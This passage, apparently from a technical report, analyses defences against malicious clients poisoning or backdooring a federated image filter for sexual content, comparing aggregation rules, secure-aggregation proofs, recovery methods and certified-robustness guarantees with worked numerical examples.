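In the one-parameter example, nine honest clients sent updates close to 1 and a malicious client sent -50. Suppose the honest values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The table compares the results when the tenth client sends -50 and when it sends 0.8:

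| Rule | Tenth client sends -50 | Tenth client sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | -4.1 | 0.98 |
| Clipping at size 2 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed from each end | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Krum, expecting one malicious client | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging five updates | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Clipping turns -50 into -2, so the sum is 7 and the average 0.7. The model still moves in the right direction, but by less than it should. The median, Krum and Multi-Krum ignore the -50.

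Replacing -50 with 0.8 removes most of the difference between the rules' results. An honest client also sent 0.8, so no rule that uses only these ten numbers can distinguish the malicious update from the honest one. The median happens to stay at 1.0 because three honest clients sent that value. Krum's result moves furthest, from 1.0 to 0.9. It does not select the malicious update, but the extra 0.8 gives the update at 0.9 closer neighbours.

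A loss of 0.02 is harmless in one round, but over 50 rounds it adds up to one full honest update under plain averaging, and an attacker with several clients can cause a larger loss. The server would need information from outside the round to tell apart the two clients that sent 0.8.

### Trusted data and past behaviour

In each round of FLTrust, the server trains on its own trusted examples to produce a reference update $\Delta_0$, and combines the clients' updates as follows:

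$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k \qquad\qquad T_k = \max(0,\cos\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between client $k$'s update and the reference. Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (3, 4) and (-50, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The server shrinks (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) to match the reference's length, and ignores (-50, 0). The average, weighted by trust score, is about (0.71, 0.69).

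Since the reference does not come from the clients, FLTrust does not need an honest majority. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences of this kind have worked with up to about 60% of clients malicious. They take more work than a median, because someone has to collect and label the examples.

Other methods follow clients over several rounds. One is FLDetector, which failed to detect EAB-FL. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, describe another, FedDMC, which groups the updates in each round, flags the outliers and keeps a running score for each client:

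$$S_r = \alpha S_{r-1} + (1-\alpha)\,s_r \qquad\qquad S_0 = 0.5$$

Here $s_r$ is 1 if the method flags the client in round $r$ and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a client flagged in three consecutive rounds scores 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74. A client flagged only in the first of three rounds scores 0.6, 0.48 and 0.38, so one unusual round has little lasting effect on an honest client's score.

This suits ten hospitals much better than a large population of phones, most of which appear once at most.

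### What the 2025 benchmark found

Most papers test a new defence against a few attacks in their own set-up, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They repeated each combination with similar and dissimilar client data, and with one or many local training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 settings.

The table shows averages for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, accuracy averaged about 71% across the defences.

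| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted model poisoning | Success rate of backdoors and label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57% | 58% |
| Norm bounding | 65% | 55% |
| Median | 69% | 55% |
| Trimmed mean | 62% | 62% |
| Krum | 60% | 9% |
| Multi-Krum | 65% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 72% | 46% |
| FLAME | 67% | 18% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips those updates to the median norm and adds noise. It was one of the few defences that did reasonably well against both kinds of attack.

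FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks but let through nearly half of the backdoors and label changes, while Krum was weaker against untargeted attacks. The ranking also changed with the data. On MNIST, the average attack success rate was 29% under Krum and 19% under FLTrust. A platform therefore cannot choose a rule based on results for one type of attack or one dataset.

The results were much worse when clients had dissimilar data. With one local step per round, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks was 51% with plain averaging, but only 46% with Multi-Krum and 44% with Krum, both of which are designed to resist attacks. Norm bounding reached 64% and FLTrust 69%, though FLTrust had the advantage of server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients with dissimilar data.

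In a separate test on MNIST, raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% reduced accuracy under untargeted attacks by about 35 points with Krum, 20 with FLAME and one with FLTrust.

Most rules based on medians or distances took 15 to 53 times as long to compute as plain averaging, which is very fast. FoolsGold, which looks for clients that behave too much alike, took 1,634 times as long, and DeepSight, which inspects each client's network in detail, took 1.7 million times as long.

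The benchmark has limits for assessing the threat to sensitive labels. All clients took part in every round, and the accuracy figures combine all classes. The averages also include attacks that mostly failed, whereas an attacker would pick BadNets, a simple backdoor that needs only altered and mislabelled pictures and succeeded on an average of 74% of chosen inputs across the CIFAR-10 tests.

### What newer defences claim

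Defences from 2025 and 2026 report strong results, but against different attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks in the tests | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAegis, by Mármol Campos and colleagues | Simplifies each client's parameters into symbols, groups similar clients and drops the smaller group | Label flipping and five kinds of model poisoning, all untargeted | Accuracy of 81% to 84% with up to 40% malicious |
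| CRAFT, by Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* | Compresses each update and gives less weight to those that compress unusually | Six kinds of untargeted model poisoning | Best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests with 36% malicious, and within 1.7 points of the best in the rest |
| FedGuard, by Jiang and colleagues | Makes clients train on extra examples from the server and checks how confidently their models classify them | Seven kinds of attack at once | Better than earlier defences with 90% malicious |
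| SMTFL, by Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SMTFL* | Scores clients by how their group's updates change the model's performance | Poisoning in every round | Finds malicious clients with over 95% accuracy and wrongly accuses at most 5% of honest ones |
| FIDELIS, by Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS* | Lets clients vote on a shared detector, then on each update | Label flipping | High accuracy at detecting poisoned updates |

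None of these claims is good evidence that a defense would stop a backdoor in a sexual-content filter. FLAegis and CRAFT target attacks that lower overall accuracy, and SMTFL relies on changes in performance that a backdoor may not cause. In FedGuard, a client could train properly on the server's extra examples and still learn a backdoor from its own, so an assessor should test that case.

The assumptions also favor the defenses. Mármol Campos and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the aggregation rule, whereas attackers in the platform's threat model do. In CRAFT's main tests, all clients have similar data, and Shome and Eiers acknowledge that small malicious changes are hard to separate from honest ones. They argue that such changes do less damage. That is reasonable for overall accuracy, but a small change may be enough to ruin accuracy on one rare label.

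Wrongly flagging honest clients is a serious problem at scale. If the server flagged 5% of the honest clients on a platform with a million clients, the platform would exclude about 50,000 honest users to remove 100 infected phones.

### Honest clients with rare data

Defences that look for outliers can discard honest updates that would help the model learn to classify rare images. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Krum discarded honest updates trained on pictures of Southwest planes.

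The median can have the same effect without rejecting any client. Suppose one parameter responds only to breastfeeding photographs, which two of ten clients hold. Those two send 5 for that parameter and the other eight send 0. The model learns something from the photographs if the server takes the average, which is 1, but nothing if it takes the median, which is 0 in every round. The effect is stronger in a recommender, because in most rounds most clients send no change for a given item.

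FLTrust has a similar weakness. If the server's trusted pictures include no breastfeeding photographs, an update from a client that has them may point at right angles to the server's reference update and receive no weight.

Overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal this harm. When Mármol Campos and colleagues ran FLAegis without any attackers, it classified 76% to 82% of clients correctly, wrongly flagging about one honest client in five. The model's overall accuracy was still 83% to 84%, almost the same as under plain averaging. Flagging clients at random would have done little harm, but if the method always flagged the same 3% of clients because they share a rare kind of picture, the model would have learned nothing from them. The experiment does not show which happened.

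In the same study, with 10% of clients malicious, FLAegis classified about 73% of clients correctly under two of the attacks, which is lower than the 90% accuracy of labeling every client benign.

One proposed remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging makes the honest contributions more alike, but a single malicious client corrupts its whole group's average. With 20% of clients malicious and groups of two, 36% of groups contain at least one malicious client. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of untargeted attacks, models trained with bucketing had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences, at 39% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

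Clipping is usually the safer choice for rare data because it reduces the influence of unusual clients without removing it, though it also leaves the attacker some influence. If a rule rejects updates, the operator can run the simulation without an attacker and count how often the rule accepts clients with each kind of rare data. If it accepts 95% of ordinary clients but only 10% of those with medical photographs, the operator knows before deployment that the rule excludes most of the medical data. Adding correctly labelled rare pictures to the trusted set may help. Fairness-weighted aggregation may also help, but it introduces the weaknesses found in Fairis and GuardFed.

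### Checks under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the separate values that most of these rules need, but the server can still enforce a limit on size if each client proves that its hidden update is within the limit. The process has four steps:

1. The client sends a commitment, which conceals its update but prevents the client from changing it later.
2. It sends the masked update, as in ordinary secure aggregation.
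3. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update behind the mask matches the commitment and lies within the limit, but reveals nothing else about it.
4. The server leaves out clients whose proofs fail and adds up the rest.

In the ten-client example with a limit of 2, a client cannot produce a valid proof for -50. It can produce one for -2, which makes the total 7 and the average 0.7, the same as with clipping. It can also produce one for 0.8. The proof therefore replaces norm bounding but does not provide the protection of a median or Krum.

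The systems RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN work this way. RoFL and ACORN enforce limits on an update's norm or on its largest value. EIFFeL can check any public condition on a single update, such as whether it points in roughly the same direction as a reference from the server.

The amount of computation these checks need depends mainly on the size of the model. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported that EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round for a digit recogniser with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. Bell and colleagues reported that an ACORN client needs up to 80 seconds to compute an update of 250,000 numbers, and that the checks add about a tenth to the data it sends. An image model with 10 million parameters is 40 times as large. If the computation grew in proportion, each phone would need up to 53 minutes per round, which is too long for most phones even when charging overnight. A platform could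 reduce the computation by training only the last layers of the network.

Zhao and colleagues consider EIFFeL too complex and propose SMTFL as a simpler compromise. SMTFL puts clients in groups of three, which combine their updates so that the server sees only the group's total. The server then checks how each total affects the model, gives all three clients the same mark, and forms new groups for the next round.

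This can identify attackers because honest clients keep changing partners. If 10% of clients are malicious, an honest client shares its group with at least one of them in 19% of rounds, while a malicious client's group always contains one. However, the method assumes malicious clients attack in every round and needs many rounds with the same clients. A total of three updates also hides much less about each person than a total of 1,000.

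FIDELIS removes the central server, but its clients examine one another's updates to vote on them, so it protects privacy less than secure aggregation does. An operator that requires secure aggregation for phones can use mostly equal weights, norm bounds backed by proofs, and tests of the finished model. Ten hospitals could instead agree to let a trusted server read their updates, and the server could then also use medians, trusted data and records of past behaviour.

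### Checks on the finished model

The operator can repeat the tests for sensitive labels, groups and backdoors on each new version of the model, whatever the server does with the updates, even under secure aggregation. Clients should not have access to the test pictures, because an attacker could train its model to perform well on them.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow attack. Suppose the platform blocks any release that loses more than three points of recall. An attacker who lowers the filter's recall by two points per release never triggers the block, but after five releases recall has fallen by ten points. The operator should therefore also compare each version with a fixed one that it trusts.

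Complaints also provide a check on features the tests leave out. If successful appeals against photograph removals suddenly double among one group of users, the operator should add similar photographs to the test and rerun it on the released model.

When a version fails, the operator can stop its release and restore an earlier one. This requires saved copies of the model and the test results for each. If nobody knows when the damage began, the operator can test a copy from the middle of training, then one from the middle of the half where recall fell, and so on. With 500 saved copies, about nine tests are enough if the damage persists once it appears.

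### Recovery after detection

Restoring an old copy of the model undoes the attack but also everything honest clients have contributed since. Malicious clients still in the federation can repeat the attack, so the operator has to exclude them or limit their influence before training resumes.

Simply subtracting a malicious client's past updates does not work. Suppose a parameter starts at 5 and should rise to 6, but a malicious update of -50 among ten clients brings it down to 0.9. The error on honest clients' data is then larger, so their updates in later rounds gradually bring the parameter back to 6. If the operator now subtracts the malicious client's contribution to the average, which was -5, the parameter jumps to 11 because the later honest updates had already corrected the damage.

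Retraining from the beginning without the malicious clients avoids this, but every honest client has to repeat its work. FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2022, reduces that work by replaying the training on the server. It estimates the update that each remaining client would have sent:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k^t = \Delta_k^t + H_k^t\,(\hat{w}_t - w_t)$$

Here $\Delta_k^t$ is the update that client $k$ originally sent in round $t$, $w_t$ is the original model and $\hat{w}_t$ is the model in the replay. The matrix $H_k^t$ approximates how the client's update changes with the model, and the server estimates it from stored updates. Errors accumulate during the replay, so the server occasionally asks clients to compute exact updates.

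The method suits a small federation better than a large one. For a model with 10 million parameters, one update is about 40 megabytes. Storing the updates of 1,000 clients in each of 500 rounds would require 20 terabytes, and many of the phones might no longer be available to compute exact updates. The server must also see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

SMTFL stores updates in encrypted form instead, and no single party holds the key. Once the system has identified a malicious client, the server can decrypt that client's updates and remove their effect only if enough of the other clients combine their shares of the key. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy returned almost to its pre-attack level. This result is encouraging for attacks on overall accuracy, but it does not show that a backdoor or a gap between groups would also disappear.

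Every recovery method also depends on correctly identifying the malicious clients. Any that the operator misses will stay in the replay, and the operator may also exclude an honest client that held the only pictures of a rare kind. Before releasing the repaired model, the operator should rerun all the label and group tests, including tests on the kinds of rare pictures that the excluded clients may have held.

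## Judging what a security guarantee proves

A test shows only how a model held up against the attacks an assessor tried, while a proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet. But papers on federated learning use "guarantee" for three different results, and an operator needs to know which one applies to a defence.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
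|---|---|---|
| Convergence | How far training ends from a good model, with at most $f$ malicious clients | The model mislabels a particular photograph |
| Certificate | Whether one prediction can change, with at most $m$ malicious clients | The prediction was wrong to begin with |
| Differential privacy | How much one client's data can change the probability of any outcome of training | Many malicious clients together change it a lot |

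### Convergence and the error that remains

The proofs behind the median, the trimmed mean and Krum are about convergence. A standard result covers the simplest case, in which each client reports one training step computed on all its data. Let $F(w)$ be the honest clients' average error and $\nabla F(w)$ its gradient, which is close to zero when small changes to the model would hardly reduce that error. Suppose that in every round the server's combined update lies within a distance $E$ of the honest clients' average. With a step size of $1/L$, after $T$ rounds

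$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L\,(F(w_0)-F_{\min})}{T} + E^2$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters, and $F_{\min}$ is the lowest possible error. Only the first term shrinks as training goes on.

If all clients drew their examples from the same source, honest updates would lie close together, and closer still if each client had more data. The server could then keep $E$ small by discarding updates that lay far from the rest. The bound on the trimmed mean's error relies on this assumption, and it falls towards zero as each client's number of examples grows.

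When honest clients differ, no rule can do this. In the earlier example of breastfeeding photographs, two of ten clients send 5 for one parameter and the rest send 0. Suppose the server knows that up to two clients may be malicious. The honest average is 1 if the two clients that send 5 are honest, and 0 if they are attackers. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule gives the same answer and is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of clients may be malicious and two kinds of honest client differ by $G$, an error of at least $\alpha G/2$ is unavoidable, even with more rounds or more data per client.

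Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses this ambiguity. The malicious clients copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence, and no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. Another attack in their survey works because most robust rules limit the combined update's distance from the honest average but not its direction. If the honest average is 0.3 and the error can be 0.5, the combined update may be -0.2, which moves the model the wrong way. The danger is greatest late in training, when honest updates are small.

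A convergence guarantee also limits how far a model's parameters move without showing whether its predictions change, as Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. If a filter flags pictures that score above 0.5 and an attacker can lower any score by 0.02, an explicit picture that scored 0.51 gets through. In a network with millions of parameters, tiny changes can add up to a much larger change in the score, so a limit on parameter movement gives little indication of which pictures are at risk.

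### A certificate from votes

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a security guarantee for each prediction. The server divides the clients into groups by applying a fixed formula to their user IDs. Each group trains its own model, and the trained models vote on the label for each image.

Suppose $n_y$ models vote for the winning label and $n_z$ for the runner-up. Each client belongs to one group, so $m$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $m$ groups. At worst, every corrupted model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner still wins if

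$$n_y - m > n_z + m \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{n_y - n_z}{2}$$

The hypothetical platform could divide its 1,000,000 clients into 500 groups of about 2,000. Suppose that 360 of the models label an explicit photograph "sexual content" and 140 label it "harmless":

| Corrupted groups | Votes for "sexual content" | Votes for "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 140 |
| 100 | 260 | 240 |
| 109 | 251 | 249 |
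| 110 | 250 | 250 |

The result stays the same with up to 109 corrupted groups. The limit is 110 if the winning label has the lower number, because FLCert breaks ties in favour of that label. The 100 infected phones in the platform's threat model can corrupt at most 100 groups, so the filter flags this photograph whatever updates they send.

With 1,000 malicious clients, each of the 500 groups may contain at least one, so the vote certifies nothing. Assigning clients to groups at random helps little, because the malicious ones would still land in about 432 groups.

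The calculation also works if the attack has already happened, which is useful because the operator sees only the actual vote. If attackers had corrupted up to 109 of the models, replacing those models with honest ones could change at most 109 votes, and "sexual content" would still win.

Cao and colleagues proved that no larger limit is possible without assumptions about how each group trains. The certificate makes no such assumptions, so it is pessimistic. It counts a group of 2,000 phones as compromised if one is malicious, even if norm bounding leaves that phone almost no influence. A failure to certify the filter against 1,000 malicious clients is therefore not evidence that they could break it.

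The proof requires the groups to be separate. If the platform starts all 500 models from last month's filter, anyone who poisoned that filter has already influenced every group's model. The server must also fix the random choices in training, so that a group's model depends only on its own clients, and no client may change groups. The platform can still use secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of each group's updates.

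### Choosing the number of groups

Dividing clients into more groups can protect predictions against more malicious clients, but each group's model then learns from less data. A unanimous vote among 500 models certifies a prediction against only 249 malicious clients. To cover the 2,000 fake accounts in its threat model, the platform would need at least 4,001 groups of about 250 clients each, and every model would have to agree.

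This problem is worse for rare labels. If 1% of phones hold explicit pictures, a group of 2,000 has about 20 such phones, but a group of 250 has two or three. Models trained on so few examples will disagree more often, which reduces the winning margin in the vote and the number of malicious clients it can tolerate.

Papers summarise the result over a test set as certified accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy at } m = \frac{\text{test inputs labelled correctly and certified against } m \text{ malicious clients}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

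The word "correctly" matters because a wrong label can also win by a wide margin. An assessor of a sexual-content filter should calculate this figure on explicit pictures alone, which gives a certified recall. If harmless pictures are included, they will dominate the figure, as they dominate ordinary accuracy.

FLCert's headline result is a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious. Its 500 groups averaged two clients each, with about 60 images per client. That was enough data to train a model on handwritten digits but would not be for most photographs. When clients had uneven mixes of digits, the highest certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 74%. The CIFAR-10 test had only 100 clients in 20 groups, so ten corrupted groups could have turned even a unanimous vote into a tie, leaving the result to the tie-break rule.

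The earlier method of Cao, Jia and Gong trains each model on $k$ clients drawn at random, so one client can belong to several groups. With $m$ of $n$ clients malicious, the share of possible groups that contain at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the winner's share of the vote must exceed the runner-up's by more than twice that amount. With 500 models trained on ten clients each, certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious and fell to zero at 61. The formula alone explains the fall. At 61, about 47% of possible groups contain a malicious client, and even a unanimous vote of 500 sampled models cannot establish a large enough lead.

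The operator usually cannot train a model for every possible group, so it must estimate the vote shares from a sample and allow for error. Suppose the platform drew 500 random groups of 2,000 clients each and the vote was again 360 to 140. If those vote shares were exact, the prediction would not change with up to 124 malicious clients. Allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence lowers that limit to a little over 80. Cao and colleagues found that they could certify more predictions with separate groups when few clients were malicious, and with random groups when many were.

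A small federation can train a model on every possible group of clients of a given size. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, and one malicious hospital belongs to nine of them, so a lead of 19 votes is enough to protect a diagnosis from it. With groups of five, each hospital belongs to half of the groups, and no diagnosis can be certified against even one malicious hospital. The guarantee for pairs requires using models that each learned from two hospitals instead of ten.

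Voting need not give phones more training work. In one test, a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single model trained across all clients. Using the models is harder because every one of them must be stored. If each has 10 million parameters, 500 models take up about 20 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone but manageable for a platform that checks photographs on its own servers.

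### Adding noise to the model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single model by adding noise. After each round, the server shrinks the model's parameters if their norm exceeds a limit $\rho$, then adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to each. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and combines their predictions by vote.

The certificate is a radius, meaning the largest change that attackers can make to their training pictures without changing the prediction. If $R$ attackers are alike and all poison the same round,

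$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,R\,Z\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,b}\;\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{P_A}-\sqrt{P_B})^2\right)}{\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are bounds on the top two labels' shares of the vote. Each attacker has weight $p$, multiplies its update by $\gamma$, takes $\tau$ training steps of size $\eta$, and poisons a share $b$ of each batch. $Z$ measures how strongly a change in the data affects the gradient. The product has one factor for each honest round after the attack, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of attackers halves the radius.

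Each factor in the product is below 1, so in theory the radius grows without limit as honest training continues. In practice, it hardly grows, because the factor is almost exactly 1 at $\rho = 15$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, which Cao and colleagues give as CRFL's default settings. To bring the factor down to 0.95, the noise on each parameter would have to be about half the maximum norm of the whole parameter vector, which would drown out what the model had learned.

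The proof also assumes that all attackers strike together in one round and are honest afterwards, and that the training error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, which is not true of deep networks. Xie and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a much simpler model. The larger problem for an operator is that the radius depends on $\gamma$ and $b$, which the attacker chooses. FLCert argues that a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, so a single client can exceed any radius.

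More noise gives a larger radius but a worse model. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), CRFL stopped the tested backdoor once the noise was large enough for the radius to cover it, but the model lost a great deal of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the cost of several defences on CIFAR10, with 1,000 clients that had uneven data:

| Rule | Accuracy | Basis of its theoretical guarantee |
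|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | None |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | Not established |
| Median | 84.2% | Convergence |
| Krum | 46.9% | Convergence |
| Voting among models | 74.2% | Certificate |
| CRFL | 64.1% | Certificate |

Voting lowered accuracy by about 12 points and CRFL by about 22. Norm bounding did not lower accuracy, and it did well in the tests at realistic shares of malicious phones, although it has no proof of this kind. An operator that chose a defense only for the strength of its theoretical guarantee would lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

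A later method may lose less accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports, for one setting, an ordinary accuracy of 76.8% and a certified accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 71.6% and 68.8% for CRFL. Its certificates are also radii, so they do not replace a limit on the number of malicious clients.

### What differential privacy can certify

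Differential privacy limits how much the result of training depends on any one client. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in one client's data, let $M$ be the randomised training process, and let $S$ be any set of possible models. Then

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one client can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. The server achieves this by clipping every update and adding noise to the sum.

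Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this limit into a certificate. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the model's average confidence in its top two labels. When $\delta$ is zero, $k$ malicious clients can at worst divide $F_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by the same factor, so the top label stays the same if

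$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

Suppose the platform's filter gives a photograph an average confidence of 0.72 for "sexual content" and 0.28 for "harmless". The limit on the number of malicious clients is $0.47/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the photograph is not certified against even one malicious client. To cover 100 clients, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.005. Even with confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.023 to cover that many.

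Such strong privacy requires a lot of noise, which makes the model less certain and brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. Xie and colleagues found that strengthening privacy increased the number of malicious clients the model could tolerate up to a point, then reduced it. Differences between clients' data also reduced that number, because they made the model less accurate.

This certificate averages over all the random choices in training, so it applies to the label that many training runs would favour on average. A platform that trains once and releases the result has no certificate for that particular model.

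The same paper proves a limit on how far an attacker can reduce its error on its chosen inputs, where lower error means a more successful attack. With $\delta = 0$, an attacker controlling $k$ clients cannot push that error below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without an attack. If the error starts at 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, five clients cannot bring it below 1.21, but the limit for 100 clients is about 0.0001, which is no protection. Stronger privacy, meaning a smaller $\varepsilon$, always raises this limit.

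Some systems apply differential privacy to individual training examples instead of whole clients. The certificate then covers a limited number of poisoned images. That might be adequate against users who mislabel a few images, but not against malware on a client, which could skip the noise that each client is supposed to add.

An operator that already uses differential privacy should therefore ask for $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of clients they cover before counting it as a defence. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is about backdoor attacks on systems that use differential privacy.

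### Certified recommendations

A recommender produces a list, so its certificate has to state how much of the list will stay the same under attack. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *PORE* that at least $r$ of a user's top $N$ items remain when an attacker adds up to $e$ fake users, whatever ratings the fake users give. PORE trains many small recommenders, each on the records of $s$ randomly chosen users, and recommends the items that appear most often in the recommenders' lists.

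The proof compares items on the user's list with items outside it. With $n$ real users, an item on the list is safe from an outside item if its share of the vote is larger by more than

$$\frac{n}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - 1$$

where the shares count only the recommenders whose sample includes that user. For the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, with samples of 200 and ten fake users, the required lead is about 40 percentage points. An item that 80% of the small recommenders chose would be safe from one that 30% chose. The full theorem also considers several outside items together, which can improve the result.

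Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three MovieLens datasets with two kinds of recommender. They report that, without an attack, its recommendations were about as good as those of an ordinary recommender trained on all the ratings. Certification reduced the performance of image models much more.

However, PORE addresses attacks that make recommendations worse in general, and its guarantee can be almost useless against attacks that promote a particular item. If nine of a user's ten recommendations are guaranteed to survive, the attacker can still put a betting video in the tenth place, and could do so for every user, giving the video an exposure ratio of 100%. Ruling this out requires a certificate that covers all ten places.

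PORE also needs a central table of everyone's ratings, which a federated recommender is meant to avoid. Dividing users into separate groups would not solve the problem, because each small recommender serves only the users in its own sample, and a user in one group would receive only one vote. To receive more votes, each phone would have to help train many recommenders, and the more it joined, the more a malicious phone could corrupt.

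### Harms outside the proof

Every certificate assumes a maximum number of malicious clients but does not prove that the actual number stays within it. The platform's vote of 360 to 140 is safe from 100 malicious clients, a figure that comes from the threat model. Enough fake accounts could quickly push the actual number above 100.

The proofs also assume that the server is honest. An insider could miscount the votes, leave out the noise or release a different filter.

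Voting certificates cover pictures containing a trigger that attackers planted during training. If attackers train models to react to sunglasses, the models vote on each picture with sunglasses separately, and a wide enough lead proves that the malicious clients did not decide the result. But someone can edit an explicit picture after training so that even models trained only by honest clients label it harmless. If 400 of 500 models then vote "harmless", the certificate proves that up to 149 malicious clients could not change the result, even though the label is wrong.

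The guarantee also covers predictions that reflect honest users' prejudices. If most users label women's beach photographs as sexual, most groups' models will learn to do the same, and the certificate will show that a few attackers could not have changed the result.

Group fairness needs a separate calculation, because a few changed predictions can all fall on the same group. Fairis's limit on each client's influence in a round does not guarantee group fairness, because it does not limit the gap between groups in the final model. Voting certificates can limit that gap, at least for a set of test photographs. Suppose that, against 100 malicious clients, 90% of women's harmless photographs have a certificate for "harmless". No attack by 100 clients can then raise the false positive rate for women above 10%. If 1% of men's harmless photographs have a certificate for the wrong label, "sexual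 content", the rate for men cannot fall below 1%. The rate for women can therefore exceed the rate for men by at most nine percentage points. This guarantee is weak if both rates were 2% before the attack, and the platform would need many more photographs with wide vote margins to lower the nine-point limit.

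## Deciding whether image recognition on a social platform needs a guarantee

Certified models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, which affects users whether or not anyone attacks. A platform therefore has to decide whether poisoning threatens its image filter seriously enough to justify the lower accuracy.

### The argument for a guarantee

The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone can open an account, and on a platform that trains on its users' phones, an account can become a client.
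2. Some users gain from corrupting the filter. A seller of explicit videos wants them to pass as harmless, while a harasser wants the filter to remove a victim's photographs.
3. The server cannot see the pictures a client trains on, so it cannot check their labels.
4. A test covers only the attacks and features that the assessor thought of.
5. A wrong label harms a particular person, who may lose an account or face a false accusation. High average accuracy is no help to that person.

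If all five hold, the platform cannot rely on trust, inspection or testing, which leaves only a proof.

The argument's weakness is that the platform controls two of the steps. It can restrict training to accounts it has checked and use only pictures its moderators can see. The fifth step applies to every wrong label, whatever the cause, so it is a reason to take care with sensitive labels in general but is little evidence about poisoning.

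### What wrong labels have cost

In 2015 Google Photos tagged a Black couple as "gorillas". One of them, the software developer Jacky Alcine, complained on Twitter. Google apologised and said it was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. But according to the BBC's *Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*, Wired reported in 2018 that Google's fix had been to block the word "gorilla" in searches and tags. The OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, adds that Google and Apple had both disabled gorilla recognition.

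In 2021 Facebook asked people who had watched a newspaper's video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Michigan Public (2021) reported that Darci Groves, a former employee, published a screenshot and said the video was more than a year old. Facebook called the prompt an algorithmic error and disabled its whole topic-recommendation feature while it investigated.

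Both companies could respond by switching something off. A photo app can manage without a "gorilla" tag, but a social platform cannot drop its "sexual content" label while it looks for a fault, so it needs an earlier version of the filter to restore.

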